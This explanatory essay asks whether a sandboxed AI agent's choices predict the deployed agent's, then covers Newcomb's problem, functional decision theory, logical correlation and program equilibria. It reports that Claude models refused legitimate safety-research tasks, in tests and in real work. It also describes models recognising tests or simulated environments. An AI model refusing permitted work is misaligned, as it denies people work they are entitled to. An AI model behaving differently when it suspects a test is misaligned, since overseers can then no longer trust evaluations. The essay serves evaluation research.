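# Whether a simulated agent's conclusions hold for the real agent

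## What a simulation can and cannot share with the real agent

People who want to know what an AI system will decide often run, or reason about, a substitute for it. For example, a laboratory puts a new language model in a sealed copy of an office network, with mailboxes, a calendar and a file server. A message from a manager orders the model to delete records that an auditor has asked for, and the model refuses. Would the released model also refuse in a real office? The same kind of question faces an investigator who re-runs an incident to see why an agent acted as it did, a negotiator who tries out an offer on a model of the other side, and philosophers who imagine a predictor that foresees a person's choice.

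*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether four models would sabotage safety research. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran the test in a simulated AI company, with the models acting as research assistants. None sabotaged the research, but two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused the work, for instance when it aimed to weaken a model's tendency to preserve itself. Sonnet 4.5 then refused two requests in the institute's real work. One was to format the scenario descriptions for the same study. The other was to help alter transcripts so that models under test would report being in ordinary use, and Sonnet 4.5 agreed to this after the researcher wrote a file explaining why the research mattered. So the simulation revealed a kind of behaviour that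 also occurs outside it. The researchers call the evidence from real work anecdotal, and two cases cannot show how often such refusals occur. The second refusal also depended heavily on what the model had just read, since a written explanation reversed it.

### The agent and its stand-ins

The *real agent* is the system whose decision we want to know, whether it runs now, ran last month or does not exist yet. The *simulated agent* is whatever we run or reason about in its place. It may be an exact copy, with the same weights (the numbers that training leaves in a model) and the same surrounding code, or a related model, such as an earlier snapshot or a sibling from the same developer. For one comparison, Souly, Kirk and colleagues could not get the snapshot of Opus 4.5, so they ran the released Opus 4.5 instead. They expected the result to hold for the snapshot too because the two had scored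 very similarly on related measures. We can also predict without running anything, from a description of the agent or a reading of its code, as when someone guesses that a new model will misbehave as often as its predecessor did.

A language model acts on its *context*, which is all the input it has when it acts: instructions, conversation, tool results and any notes it has kept. Its *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that determines what it does given what it observes. A *sandbox* is a closed environment where its actions affect nothing outside. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built a sandbox that resembles the office above. It is a company's Slack workspace, planted with private messages, where AI agents divide up a team's work on behalf of four employees. The sandbox at UK AISI contained even less of an office. A second language model wrote the user's messages and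 made up the replies to the tested model's tool calls, so the files and servers existed only as text.

### When the inference is certain

Text can be enough to simulate an office for the model, because text is all that the model receives in a real office too. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes the more general point that an AI agent perceives its environment only through a "stream of bits", so a simulator can in principle supply an identical stream.

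One can write the agent's action as

a = F(θ, x, r)

where F is the program, θ the weights, x the context and r the random draws. (A language model picks each next piece of text by a weighted lottery, and r records how the lottery came out.) A program is a function in the mathematician's sense: the same arguments give the same value. If F, θ, x and r are the same in the sandbox and in the office, then a is the same, and the inference from the simulated agent to the real one is certain. Nothing else has to match. The date, the building and the question whether any auditor exists make no difference except through what they put into x. Kovarik and colleagues describe a language model in much these terms, as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, prompt and sampling settings. Those fix the odds of each action; to fix one particular action, the draws have to go on the list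 too.

An agent takes many steps, and the environment's reply to each action is added to the context for the next step. If the starting context, every reply and every random draw are the same in the simulation as in the real run, the agent takes all the same actions. If even one file listing comes back in a different order, the actions are no longer guaranteed to match, though the agent may well make the same decision.

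How hard it is to build a simulation that the agent can't distinguish from reality depends on how much the agent interacts with the world. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, two donors are each willing to give to a charity if the other gives too. Each hands a trusted third party a program that reads a list of numbers, the results of earlier simulated rounds, and returns a sum of up to $100,000. The list is the program's only input, and the third party can reproduce it perfectly. If the programs instead sent the money themselves from their owners' online accounts, the third party would have to build indistinguishable replicas of the banks. Kovarik and colleagues find it plausible that the difficulty rises sharply with the amount of interaction. A model with mailboxes and a file server is much closer to the banking case than to the program that only reads a list.

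"The same" has two meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* distinguishes. Things are *qualitatively identical* to the degree that they share properties, so two poodles are more alike than a poodle and a Great Dane. *Numerical identity* holds only between a thing and itself. The copy in the sandbox and the released model on a customer's server are numerically distinct, however alike they are. To predict what one will do from the other, we only need them to be alike in the respects that affect the decision, just as we can use one pocket calculator to predict what another of the same make will display. Numerical identity would not be enough for prediction, because a thing can change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* gives the example of a single poker that is hot at one time and cold at another. Similarly, the same running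 model can refuse an order on Monday and obey it on Tuesday, after a different conversation.

### Three ways to fall short

A simulation can differ from the real case in its agent, its situation or its random draws. The agent differs if a laboratory tests a snapshot of a model, then trains the model for two more weeks before release. The situation differs if an order to delete records stands alone in the sandbox but follows forty messages about an audit in the real office. Even when the same model reads the same message, the random draws can differ and produce a different first word. *Fidelity*, the closeness of a simulation to the real case, is therefore best assessed separately for the agent, the situation and the draws, since a perfect match in one doesn't guarantee even a close match in the others.

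Even in a perfect simulation, an exact copy of a model can act differently from the original because each samples its actions at random. Suppose the model refuses the manager's order 95% of the time. A copy tested once in a flawless replica of the office will very probably refuse, but the released model will carry out about fifty of every thousand such orders. Testers could estimate this rate by running the simulation more times, but they still couldn't be sure what the model would do on the next order.

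In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI ran an unreleased model on conversations that users had held with its predecessor. The simulation used the real agent, but its situation differed from deployment in two ways. The conversations were old, and the surrounding software and tools only approximated those of the live product. After the release, the researchers could separate the effects of these differences by running the model again in the simulated environment on conversations from its own period of use. Any gap between that run and the model's behaviour in the live product came from the environment, and any gap between that run and the original forecast came from the conversations.

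Some mismatches are harmless, because although identical arguments guarantee an identical action, different arguments may produce it too if the difference doesn't affect the policy's output. Souly, Kirk and colleagues varied their scenarios piece by piece. Whether the research was to change the tested model or some other model made no difference to the overall refusal rate. But the two Claude models refused far more often when the purpose of the research touched on matters such as self-preservation than when it concerned, say, better performance in mathematics. A simulation that got the target model wrong would still have predicted the overall rate, while one that got the purpose wrong would have missed it badly. Researchers find out which details matter by varying them, so they can miss an important detail if they haven't thought of it.

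### When the agent suspects something

A policy may well respond to signs that its world is fake. If an agent notices that it is in a simulation, that is a case of the different situation, one of the three mismatches. Suppose the simulated agent concludes that it is in a simulation and the real agent, with the same program and the same random draws, does not. Their contexts must have differed somewhere, because identical inputs would have produced identical reasoning and actions.

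An agent can work out from mundane details that its environment is simulated. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes AI agents that look after a crew in a simulated habitat. In early trials the agents realised that the habitat was simulated, partly because the sensors' timestamps counted up from zero and two readings within one watch carried the same time. The experimenters then added calendar dates and made the clock advance slightly with every tool call. In the 672 episodes they later analysed, the agents used "simulation" or a related word in three reports, but never to claim that they were in one. The paper acknowledges that this shows only what the agents wrote, and that they may still have believed the habitat was simulated.

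A model can also suspect a simulation without a real flaw to notice. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested an OpenAI model in simulated hacking exercises. It pointed out genuine faults in the simulation, but also faults that a manual check could not find. A model with that habit may also be suspicious in real work, in which case the suspicion does not make the simulation differ from deployment. The case study by Souly, Kirk and colleagues distinguishes suspicion caused by the environment, such as a tool reply that looks made up, from suspicion caused by the task. A model asked to help retrain itself, for example, might suspect a test anywhere. If the same tasks come up in deployment, so will task-driven suspicion, and the simulation still represents the real case. But many of the tasks that worry evaluators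 most are ones that nobody yet gives to models in earnest. In that study's checks, models could pick out the sabotage scenarios, but they mostly did no better than guessing when they compared sandboxed runs of everyday coding tasks with real ones, and the best reached 62%.

So far, "suspicion" has meant two different things. *Evaluation awareness* is when a model recognises or suspects that someone is testing it. *Simulation awareness* is when it recognises or suspects that the people, services or world it deals with are not real. Either can occur without the other. A company that sends its own staff a fake phishing e-mail is testing them in the real world. A hacker who practises on dummy machines knows they are dummies but need not think that anyone is testing his honesty.

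*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's belief that its environment is simulated from its belief that it is being tested, because the two can bias a result in opposite directions. A model that thinks its victims are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, so the sandbox overstates the danger. If the model recognises a test of its conduct, however, it may behave well because of the test, and the sandbox then understates the danger. (The incident investigated in the paper is more complicated, because the model described real people as simulated.) Models also do not always voice the two suspicions together. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, the models' visible reasoning on hazardous tasks suggested that they suspected an evaluation in 19% of single-turn episodes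 and 6% of longer ones, yet they rarely remarked that the environment was simulated, although the camera pictures were plainly not photographs. *Propensity Inference* (2026) does not separate the two. Its classifier counts a model as aware of evaluation if it suspects that its environment is simulated, so readers cannot tell from the combined count which way the results are biased.

### Two senses in which a verdict can bind

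Suppose a good copy of the released model refuses an order in a sandbox. Its refusal may be evidence of what the released model will do, and it may also give the released model a reason to refuse. These are largely independent, though people easily confuse them. The released model may never hear of the sandbox. If it refuses, it does so because the same policy has received the same order, not because the copy refused. If someone instead tells the released model what its copy decided and asks it to be consistent, it may have some reason to refuse. But the copy never had that message in its context, so the copy's refusal becomes weaker evidence of what the released model will do.

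Kovarik and colleagues give a case in which a simulation's result gives the real agents no reason to act the same way and is poor evidence of what they will do. Two AI agents are about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A computer first simulates the pair playing the game and shows the real agents the result. Suppose the simulated pair cooperated. The simulated pair had no simulation to watch, so the real agents know that they are real, and each knows that its choice can no longer influence the other's. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player would gain by changing its choice alone, so the simulated cooperation gives the real agents no reason to cooperate. It is also poor evidence of what they will do,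 because they have seen the simulation's result and the simulated pair had not.

Kovarik and colleagues give two possible reasons for an agent to cooperate. The first is that an agent that cannot tell whether it is the simulated one has an ordinary motive to cooperate, since the other side may be watching the simulation and may respond to what it sees. This argument needs no unusual theory of rational choice. The second applies even if nobody is watching. The agent and its copy reason alike, so if the agent cooperates, its copy probably does too, though neither influences the other. Whether such a link gives the agent a reason to act depends on one's view of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of one's choice, and decision theorists disagree about that problem.

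## Newcomb's predictor and the prisoner's twin

A woman stands in front of two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted she would take just that box. Nothing she does now can change what is in the boxes. Should she take one box or both?

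This is Newcomb's problem, which Nozick (1969) first published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. So far as the chooser knows, his predictor has never been wrong about her. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis on how such a predictor could work. It could make a replica of the chooser, put it in a replica of her predicament, and see whether it takes the thousand. The chooser is then the real agent and her replica is the simulated agent, and the predictor is right whenever the two choose alike.

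Philosophers still disagree about what she should do. In a 2020 survey cited in Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

People who take one box often reason from evidence. According to *evidential decision theory*, the best act is the one the agent would be most pleased to learn she had done. If the woman learns that she has taken only the opaque box, she can expect $1,000,000, because a good predictor will have foreseen her choice. According to *causal decision theory*, the best act is the one with the best effects, and her choice has no effect on what is in the opaque box. Whether that box is full or empty, she gets $1,000 more by taking both, so she should take both, although people who reason this way nearly always find the opaque box empty.

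### The twin in the other room

A second player can take the predictor's place. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her perfect psychological twin. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The twins cannot communicate, but each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does.

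A causal reasoner defects, because defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An evidential reasoner cooperates, because her own cooperation would be strong evidence that her twin will cooperate too.

Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure. Neal illustrates the likeness with a story in which Alice and Sue are embezzling from their employer, and each has authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. On the morning of the payments, each learns that she may change hers into a payment of $1,000 to herself. Alice gets the million only if Sue passes up her own thousand, which Alice cannot influence. Whatever Sue does, Alice can gain an extra thousand by changing her payment. Sue's payment therefore corresponds to Newcomb's opaque box, and Alice's thousand to the transparent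 one. If Sue thinks as Alice does, Sue's decision is also a good forecast of Alice's, and for Lewis it makes no difference that nobody uses it as one.

José Luis Bermúdez disputes Lewis's claim that the two problems are the same, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes, 2013) defends Lewis against him. One of Bermúdez's arguments is that a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma by definition knows nothing about the other's choice, whereas in Newcomb's problem the forecast and the choice are correlated. Neal regards this as a quarrel over words. His own reservation is that Sue simulates Alice no better than she simulates Mary, another embezzler of the same type, so Sue's decision is not a forecast about Alice in particular. That may be true of ordinary prisoners, but it has little force against an exact copy of Alice, whose decision would be as specific a forecast about her as anyone could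 make.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, *functional decision theory*. The agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. Her twin computes the same function, so she imagines either both of them cooperating or both defecting. She prefers the million she gets if both cooperate to the thousand she gets if both defect, so she cooperates. In Newcomb's problem she takes one box, because the predictor's accurate model of her gives the same output she does.

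*Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* (Heighn, 2022) compares the twins to two calculators that both compute 2 + 2. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who sees a 4 on one display knows that the other also shows a 4, because both compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. The behaviour of two systems subjunctively depends on a function when both systems compute it. The systems need not share a design or a history. If humans and aliens had built calculators independently, the displays would still agree.

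A mere coincidence is different. Suppose a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

Functional and evidential reasoners choose differently in the *smoking lesion* problem. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. A simple evidential reasoner gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. (Defenders of the evidential theory often answer that she would notice her craving first, and that the craving would already have given her this evidence.) A functional reasoner smokes. The lesion contains no model of her and does not work out what she will decide, so she has no reason to imagine it absent when she imagines abstaining.

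Leslie (1991) had earlier used the term "quasi-causing" for what a person does to an exact double in the other half of the universe. If Leslie throws a stone, his double throws one too, so he can get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. He held that quasi-causing is as good as causing for getting things done, which a causal decision theorist would deny.

### Objections to the functional theory

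Causal decision theorists reply that people who take one box end up richer because Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. One can always invent a problem that rewards a silly rule, such as one where a predictor pays only those who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor pays according to the act it forecasts, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can collect by predictably taking one box. They add that the objection assumes that taking one box is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

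A causal reasoner will still object that she can take a thousand dollars and that nothing she does now can empty the other box. The reply does not refute that argument, but it does show that she needs it to defend taking both boxes, and cannot rely on the claim that the predictor is unfair.

A more technical difficulty is that the functional reasoner has to reason from an impossibility. If her function gives "cooperate" on a certain input, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 gives 7336. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to work out what would happen if it gave "defect" instead. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap the main drawback of their theory relative to the causal one. They considered letting the agent ask what would happen if she used a different function, but that does not help, because she would then have to imagine every predictor of her actual function forecasting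 as if it behaved like the other one. They argue in their defence that people manage such reasoning anyway. Mathematicians comfortably suppose that the twin prime conjecture is false, though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The forum post *Distance Functions are Hard* points to how little anyone understands this skill. The supposition "if 0 = 1" gives people nothing useful to reason about, while "if the Modularity Theorem were false" seems to describe a world they can think about.

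The theory also gives advice that most people reject. In one version of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if the woman would leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. When she does see both full, a functional reasoner still leaves the thousand, whereas causal and evidential reasoners take it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her to a traveller dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will rescue him only if he will pay her $1,000 when they reach the city. Once he is safe, paying gains him nothing, but only someone who would pay gets the ride, and many people feel that he should pay. The two cases have the same structure, but a critic can accept that it is better to be the kind of person who pays and still deny that paying is rational after the rescue.

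The transparent version also requires more of the simulation. To predict what the woman will do when she sees a full box, the predictor has to show the replica a full box too.

### How accurate the simulation must be

An evidential reasoner needs to know how often the simulated choice matches the real one. Let R be the probability that the forecast is right, whichever choice the woman makes. Her expected winnings are

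one box: R × 1,000,000

both boxes: R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000

The first sum is larger when R is above 0.5005, so a simulation that is right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, is accurate enough.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with smaller differences between payoffs, mutual cooperation might pay each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the twin matches the agent's choice with probability m, cooperating is worth 3m on average, and defecting is worth m + 4(1 − m), or 4 − 3m. Cooperating is better only when m is above 2/3. A 60% match rate, which was more than enough when a million dollars was at stake, is therefore too low here.

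One formula covers both cases. In the second game, the twin's cooperation is worth 3 to the agent, and her own defection is worth 1. In Newcomb's problem the corresponding amounts are $1,000,000 and $1,000. If the ratio between them is G, the threshold is

1/2 + 1/(2G)

The match must exceed 0.5005 when G = 1,000, 0.55 when G = 10, 2/3 when G = 3, and about 0.95 when G = 1.1. So no level of fidelity is enough for every decision. The less the other's cooperation is worth compared with the temptation to defect, the closer the match has to be.

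Not everyone's intuitions follow the formula. Neal quotes Nozick as presuming that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take only one.

A high overall success rate can also be misleading. Suppose 95% of people take one box, and a predictor always forecasts one box. It is right 95% of the time, but the opaque box is full whatever a person chooses, so the choice is no evidence about what the box contains. Neal reports from Lewis that when accuracy differs between the two choices, the average of the two rates has to exceed 0.5005 for the evidence to favor taking one box. This predictor's average is 0.5, because it is right about everyone who takes one box and wrong about everyone who takes both.

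The predictor's success rate must also hold for the particular contestant, given everything she knows. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle with a 99% success rate asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, so she can no longer use the 99% rate to infer what would follow from taking one box.

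Knowledge can weaken the link between prisoners in the same way. Alice can learn something about Sue's decision from her own if she knows little about how embezzlers behave, but if she has watched many of them, her own case hardly changes her estimate. On Neal's assumptions, an evidential reasoner in Alice's place cooperates if her prior knowledge amounts to fewer than about 1,000 observed cases, half of them cooperative.

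### Why a causal reasoner ignores the accuracy

A causal reasoner can accept every figure above and still take both boxes. Let q be the probability, before she decides, that the opaque box is full. She values one box at 1,000,000q and both boxes at 1,000,000q + 1,000. The difference is $1,000 for any q, and R does not appear in it. An evidential reasoner assigns a higher probability to a full box when she considers taking one box than when she considers taking both. A causal reasoner uses the same q for both options because neither changes what is in the box. Raising the predictor's accuracy from 51% to 99.99% does not change this argument.

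One-boxers ask why someone who takes both boxes isn't rich if she is so clever. Neal answers with an *impersonal* version of the problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. It fills all the opaque boxes if most people in the population take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Participants learn the size of the majority, say 80%, but not which choice the majority made. A participant who considers herself typical should then believe, with 80% probability, that her own choice is the majority's, so a simple evidential reasoner takes one box. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one.

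Neal extends this to forecasts of individuals that rest on statistics about groups, such as people's education or ancestry. If the woman knew which influences had shaped both her choice and the statistics, even most evidential reasoners would agree that she should take both boxes, whatever those influences were. So, he argues, she should take both without knowing them. Arif Ahmed, a defender of the evidential theory, rejects this step. He argues that her choice is evidence of what is in the box only until she learns the facts, so she faces two different problems and may rationally choose differently in them. Further argument seems unlikely to settle the dispute, since Neal's step is compelling only to someone who already thinks that a choice should not be judged by what it indicates but does not cause.

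### The chooser may be the simulation

A prediction can also be accurate enough to change a causal reasoner's answer. Neal thinks statistics could never make a predictor right 9,999 times in 10,000, because someone's choice may depend on whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil breaks. Only a detailed simulation of her thoughts and surroundings would capture that. He then assumes a functionalist view of the mind, on which such a simulation would be conscious. The woman deciding in front of the boxes therefore cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one.

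If she is real, she loses $1,000 by taking one box. If she is simulated, her choice comes before the predictor fills the real box, and by "taking" one box she causes a million dollars to go into it. With an even chance of being either, the causal advantage of taking one box is

1/2 × (−1,000) + 1/2 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

So causal and evidential reasoners both take one box. By the same arithmetic, any chance of being the simulation above 1 in 1,001 is enough, not just an even one.

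But the million goes to the real woman, and the simulated one probably ceases to exist soon after choosing. If the simulated woman cares only about what happens to herself, her choice as a simulation affects nothing she wants. She should then decide as if she were real, and a causal reasoner would again take both boxes. The argument works only if the simulated woman cares about what the real one receives.

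Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the simulated chooser not to care about the real woman, since the two have almost identical thoughts and neither is ever sure which of them she is. He even doubts that such indifference is coherent. A person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cares nothing for a near-duplicate should care nothing for her own future self. This is the most disputable step, since many people think that concern for one's own future is special. But the argument needs only a little concern. If the chance of being simulated is even, the simulated chooser need only value a dollar for the real woman more than a thousandth as much as a dollar for herself. An agent that wants money for a charity rather than for itself needs no such concern, because its simulated and real versions want the same charity funded.

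Neal acknowledges other limits to the argument. One could object that a chooser who doubts whether the boxes are already full is no longer facing Newcomb's problem. If a simulation would not be conscious, the woman knows she is not one, and Neal would treat the forecast like one based on group statistics. A perfect simulation of a human is also impossible under current physics, though a program on a digital computer can be copied exactly, along with an artificial environment. Neal leaves open whether the right choice is the same for an AI as for a human, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs make two conscious beings or one. An AI model that cannot tell a test from its real task is in a similar position to the woman, provided someone acts on the test's result. On Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, which does not require a simulation, she should take one box even if the predictor's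 model of her is only a set of accurate notes on scratch paper.

Real and simulated choosers don't always have to act alike, either. In another of Neal's cases, the predictor runs three simulations of a woman and goes by the majority, and all four choosers may decide at random. If each takes both boxes with a probability of about 1 in 6,000, the real woman can expect eight cents more than the $1,000,000 she would get if all four always took one box. She comes out ahead because taking both boxes earns her an extra $1,000, while a single simulation that takes both is outvoted. Neal takes this gain to refute the idea that the choosers are a single person who must make a single choice. It doesn't refute the functional theory, because that theory's preferred formulation has the agent choose a policy, and all four choosers here use the same policy with different random draws.

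### A twin who is not quite the same

The forum post *Logical Correlation* starts with a twin whose right index fingernail is slightly longer than the other's. The twins are now strictly different systems, but nobody would stop cooperating because of that. The post then turns to a program that gives the same output as the agent for completely different reasons. For example, two models might both refuse to delete some records, one because an audit is under way and the other because the message contains the word "auditor". If the next message mentions "the people checking the accounts" instead, the second model deletes the records. The earlier refusals matched by luck, so the second model's refusal was poor evidence of what the first would do in any other case. Neither model has reason to think that if it decided differently, the other would too.

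*Logical correlation* is the degree to which the outputs of similar but not identical programs vary together because of how the programs compute. It is complete for exact copies and should fall as the programs diverge. According to the post, there is no established way to measure it.

One of the post's proposals compares both the outputs and the *execution traces*, the records of what is in a program's memory after each step. For two programs on a Turing machine, an idealised computer that works on a tape, the score is

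1 + d − e^(−S)

where d is the distance between the outputs and S adds up the differences between the tapes, counted back from the last step, with earlier steps weighted less. A score of zero means the closest match. The score goes wrong with a program that does everything the original does but with left and right swapped on the tape. It is plainly the same computation, yet its trace looks quite different. The score also misjudges a contrarian program, one that runs the original and then flips every bit of the answer. Anyone who knows the original's output knows the contrarian's, but the formula rates the contrarian as less similar than an unrelated program that happens to give the same output. A commenter on the post asks why the measure should be a distance at all, since ordinary correlations can be negative.

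A more elaborate proposal compares programs by causal influence. It measures how much each cell of the tape contributed, at each step, to one bit of the output. The measure is the *Shapley value*, which game theorists use to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Here it is the average effect of flipping a cell, taken over the possible combinations of other flips. Two programs are similar if their patterns of influence are similar. To recognise mirrored programs, the formula may rearrange the cells of one tape until the patterns fit best. But free rearrangement makes too many programs look alike, while a penalty for complicated rearrangements makes the mirrored program look less similar again. The method also fails on two programs that work out the same two halves of an answer in opposite order.

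*Logical Correlation* also considers running both programs on many starting tapes and measuring how much one program's history reveals about the other's. This requires many runs and inputs that one can vary. A worse flaw in the measure as it stands is that a full history includes the starting tape, so if both programs start from the same tape, either history reveals everything the other program did, however differently the two programs work.

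These failures may all come from the difficulty of defining when two algorithms are conceptually the same. *Distance Functions are Hard* describes how four or five people spent a couple of hours in 2018 trying to find such a definition. They worked with mathematical proofs, which correspond closely to programs, and counted two proofs as alike if a chain of small valid edits led from one to the other. They then found that this definition also counts entirely different proofs of the same theorem as alike, because one can append a short proof to a long one, which is a small edit, and then delete the long one bit by bit. The post suggests that similarity may depend on what one cares about, in which case no neutral measure exists.

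### Cooperation on a noisy signal

Agents can nevertheless cooperate when they have only a rough measure of how similar they are. Earlier work let each player's program read the other's entire source code before acting. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) instead gives each program a single number, a noisy measure of how different the two programs are. Two people each submit a policy that plays a Prisoner's Dilemma for them. In the simplest version, each policy is a threshold. The policy cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than its threshold, and otherwise it defects. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy.

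With the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 again, suppose both players submit a threshold of 1. The gap is zero and the noise never exceeds 1, so both policies always cooperate. Now suppose one player lowers her threshold to 0.9 to defect a little. The gap is now 0.1, so her policy cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.8 and defects 20% of the time. The other policy cooperates when the noise is at most 0.9 and defects 10% of the time. Her own defections raise her average payoff by 0.2, but the other policy's defections lower it by 0.3. She is worse off, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

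This result requires no view on Newcomb's problem. Each person's choice of policy affects the signal, which affects what the other policy does, so a causal reasoner has an ordinary reason to submit a policy that cooperates with similar policies. She has no such reason in the twin's dilemma, where nothing passes between the rooms. With this noise, the result holds only if the other's cooperation is worth at least twice what one gains by defecting. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, since neither person gains by switching to a cooperative policy when the other's policy never cooperates.

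Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable signal, even one with only two values, can support any outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure against a hostile opponent. But they tailor the signal to the desired outcome, so their proof does not show that a natural measure of similarity would have the same effect.

They also tested the idea with neural networks, in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. When they trained randomly initialised networks against each other, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, and in each of the 26 runs at least one network scored below −5. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage, then partly unlearned it when trained against each other.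 Of the 28 pairs, 26 settled into partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 runs was about −2.77. The difference signal in these runs was the average distance between the two networks' outputs over a sample of inputs, plus noise, so the networks could cooperate without any comparison of how they arrived at those outputs.

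## Programs that read and run each other

Two charitable funds each have $10,000 to give away. Each values money spent against global warming at 2 units per dollar and money spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. Each fund counts 40,000 units of good if both give to the climate, but only 30,000 if both clean streets. The two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each gains 10,000 units by switching from the climate to its own streets, whatever the other does. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, ask what would change if AI systems managed both funds and anyone could read the systems' source code.

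In a *program game*, each player hands in a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other program's code as input, may analyse or run it, and then outputs a move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that the programs could also be prompts that language models carry out. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player could do better by handing in a different one. Ordinary causal reasoning is enough here, as in the games with a similarity signal. The programs need not be rational, because they only carry out their code.

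The payoffs below are again 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program compares the opponent's code with its own. If the two are identical it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If Alice and Bob both submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. Several authors have found this program independently since the 1980s. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself.

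CliqueBot compares the programs' text, so it can fail because of a difference that doesn't affect what they do. In episode 49 of the AXRP podcast, Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of an extra space. If Bob's file contains a space that Alice's lacks, the comparison fails, both programs defect and each player gets 1. The same happens if Alice writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and Bob writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact text. The two funds would still find this difficult, since each might need code for its own causes.

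A looser check of the text is easy to cheat. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

Programs that compare text can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, proved that they can sustain any payoffs the players can reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least what she would get if the others tried to minimise her payoff. Game theorists call such a result a *folk theorem*. For example, Alice's program might cooperate 60% of the time and Bob's might always cooperate, with both programs always defecting if either text differs from the agreed one. Alice then averages 3.4 and Bob 1.8. Bob has no reason to hand in another program, because he would get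 at most 1. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about folk theorems because they allow good outcomes but also many that are barely better than punishment.

### Looking for a proof

A second design, which Barasz and colleagues call FairBot, replaces the comparison with a search for a proof, in a standard formal system of arithmetic, that the opponent's program will cooperate with FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

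FairBot's move against another FairBot is harder to work out. Each program's move depends on what it can prove about the other's, so the reasoning seems circular, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent.

According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic, if the system can prove the sentence "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can also prove S itself. The system can therefore prove such an "if" sentence only for statements that it can prove anyway, even if it is sound and its proofs are in fact reliable.

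Let S be "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose there is a proof of S. Each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and its code will then make it cooperate, so S is true. This argument uses only the text of the two programs, so the formal system can carry it out. The system therefore proves "if there is a proof of S, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, it also proves S. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

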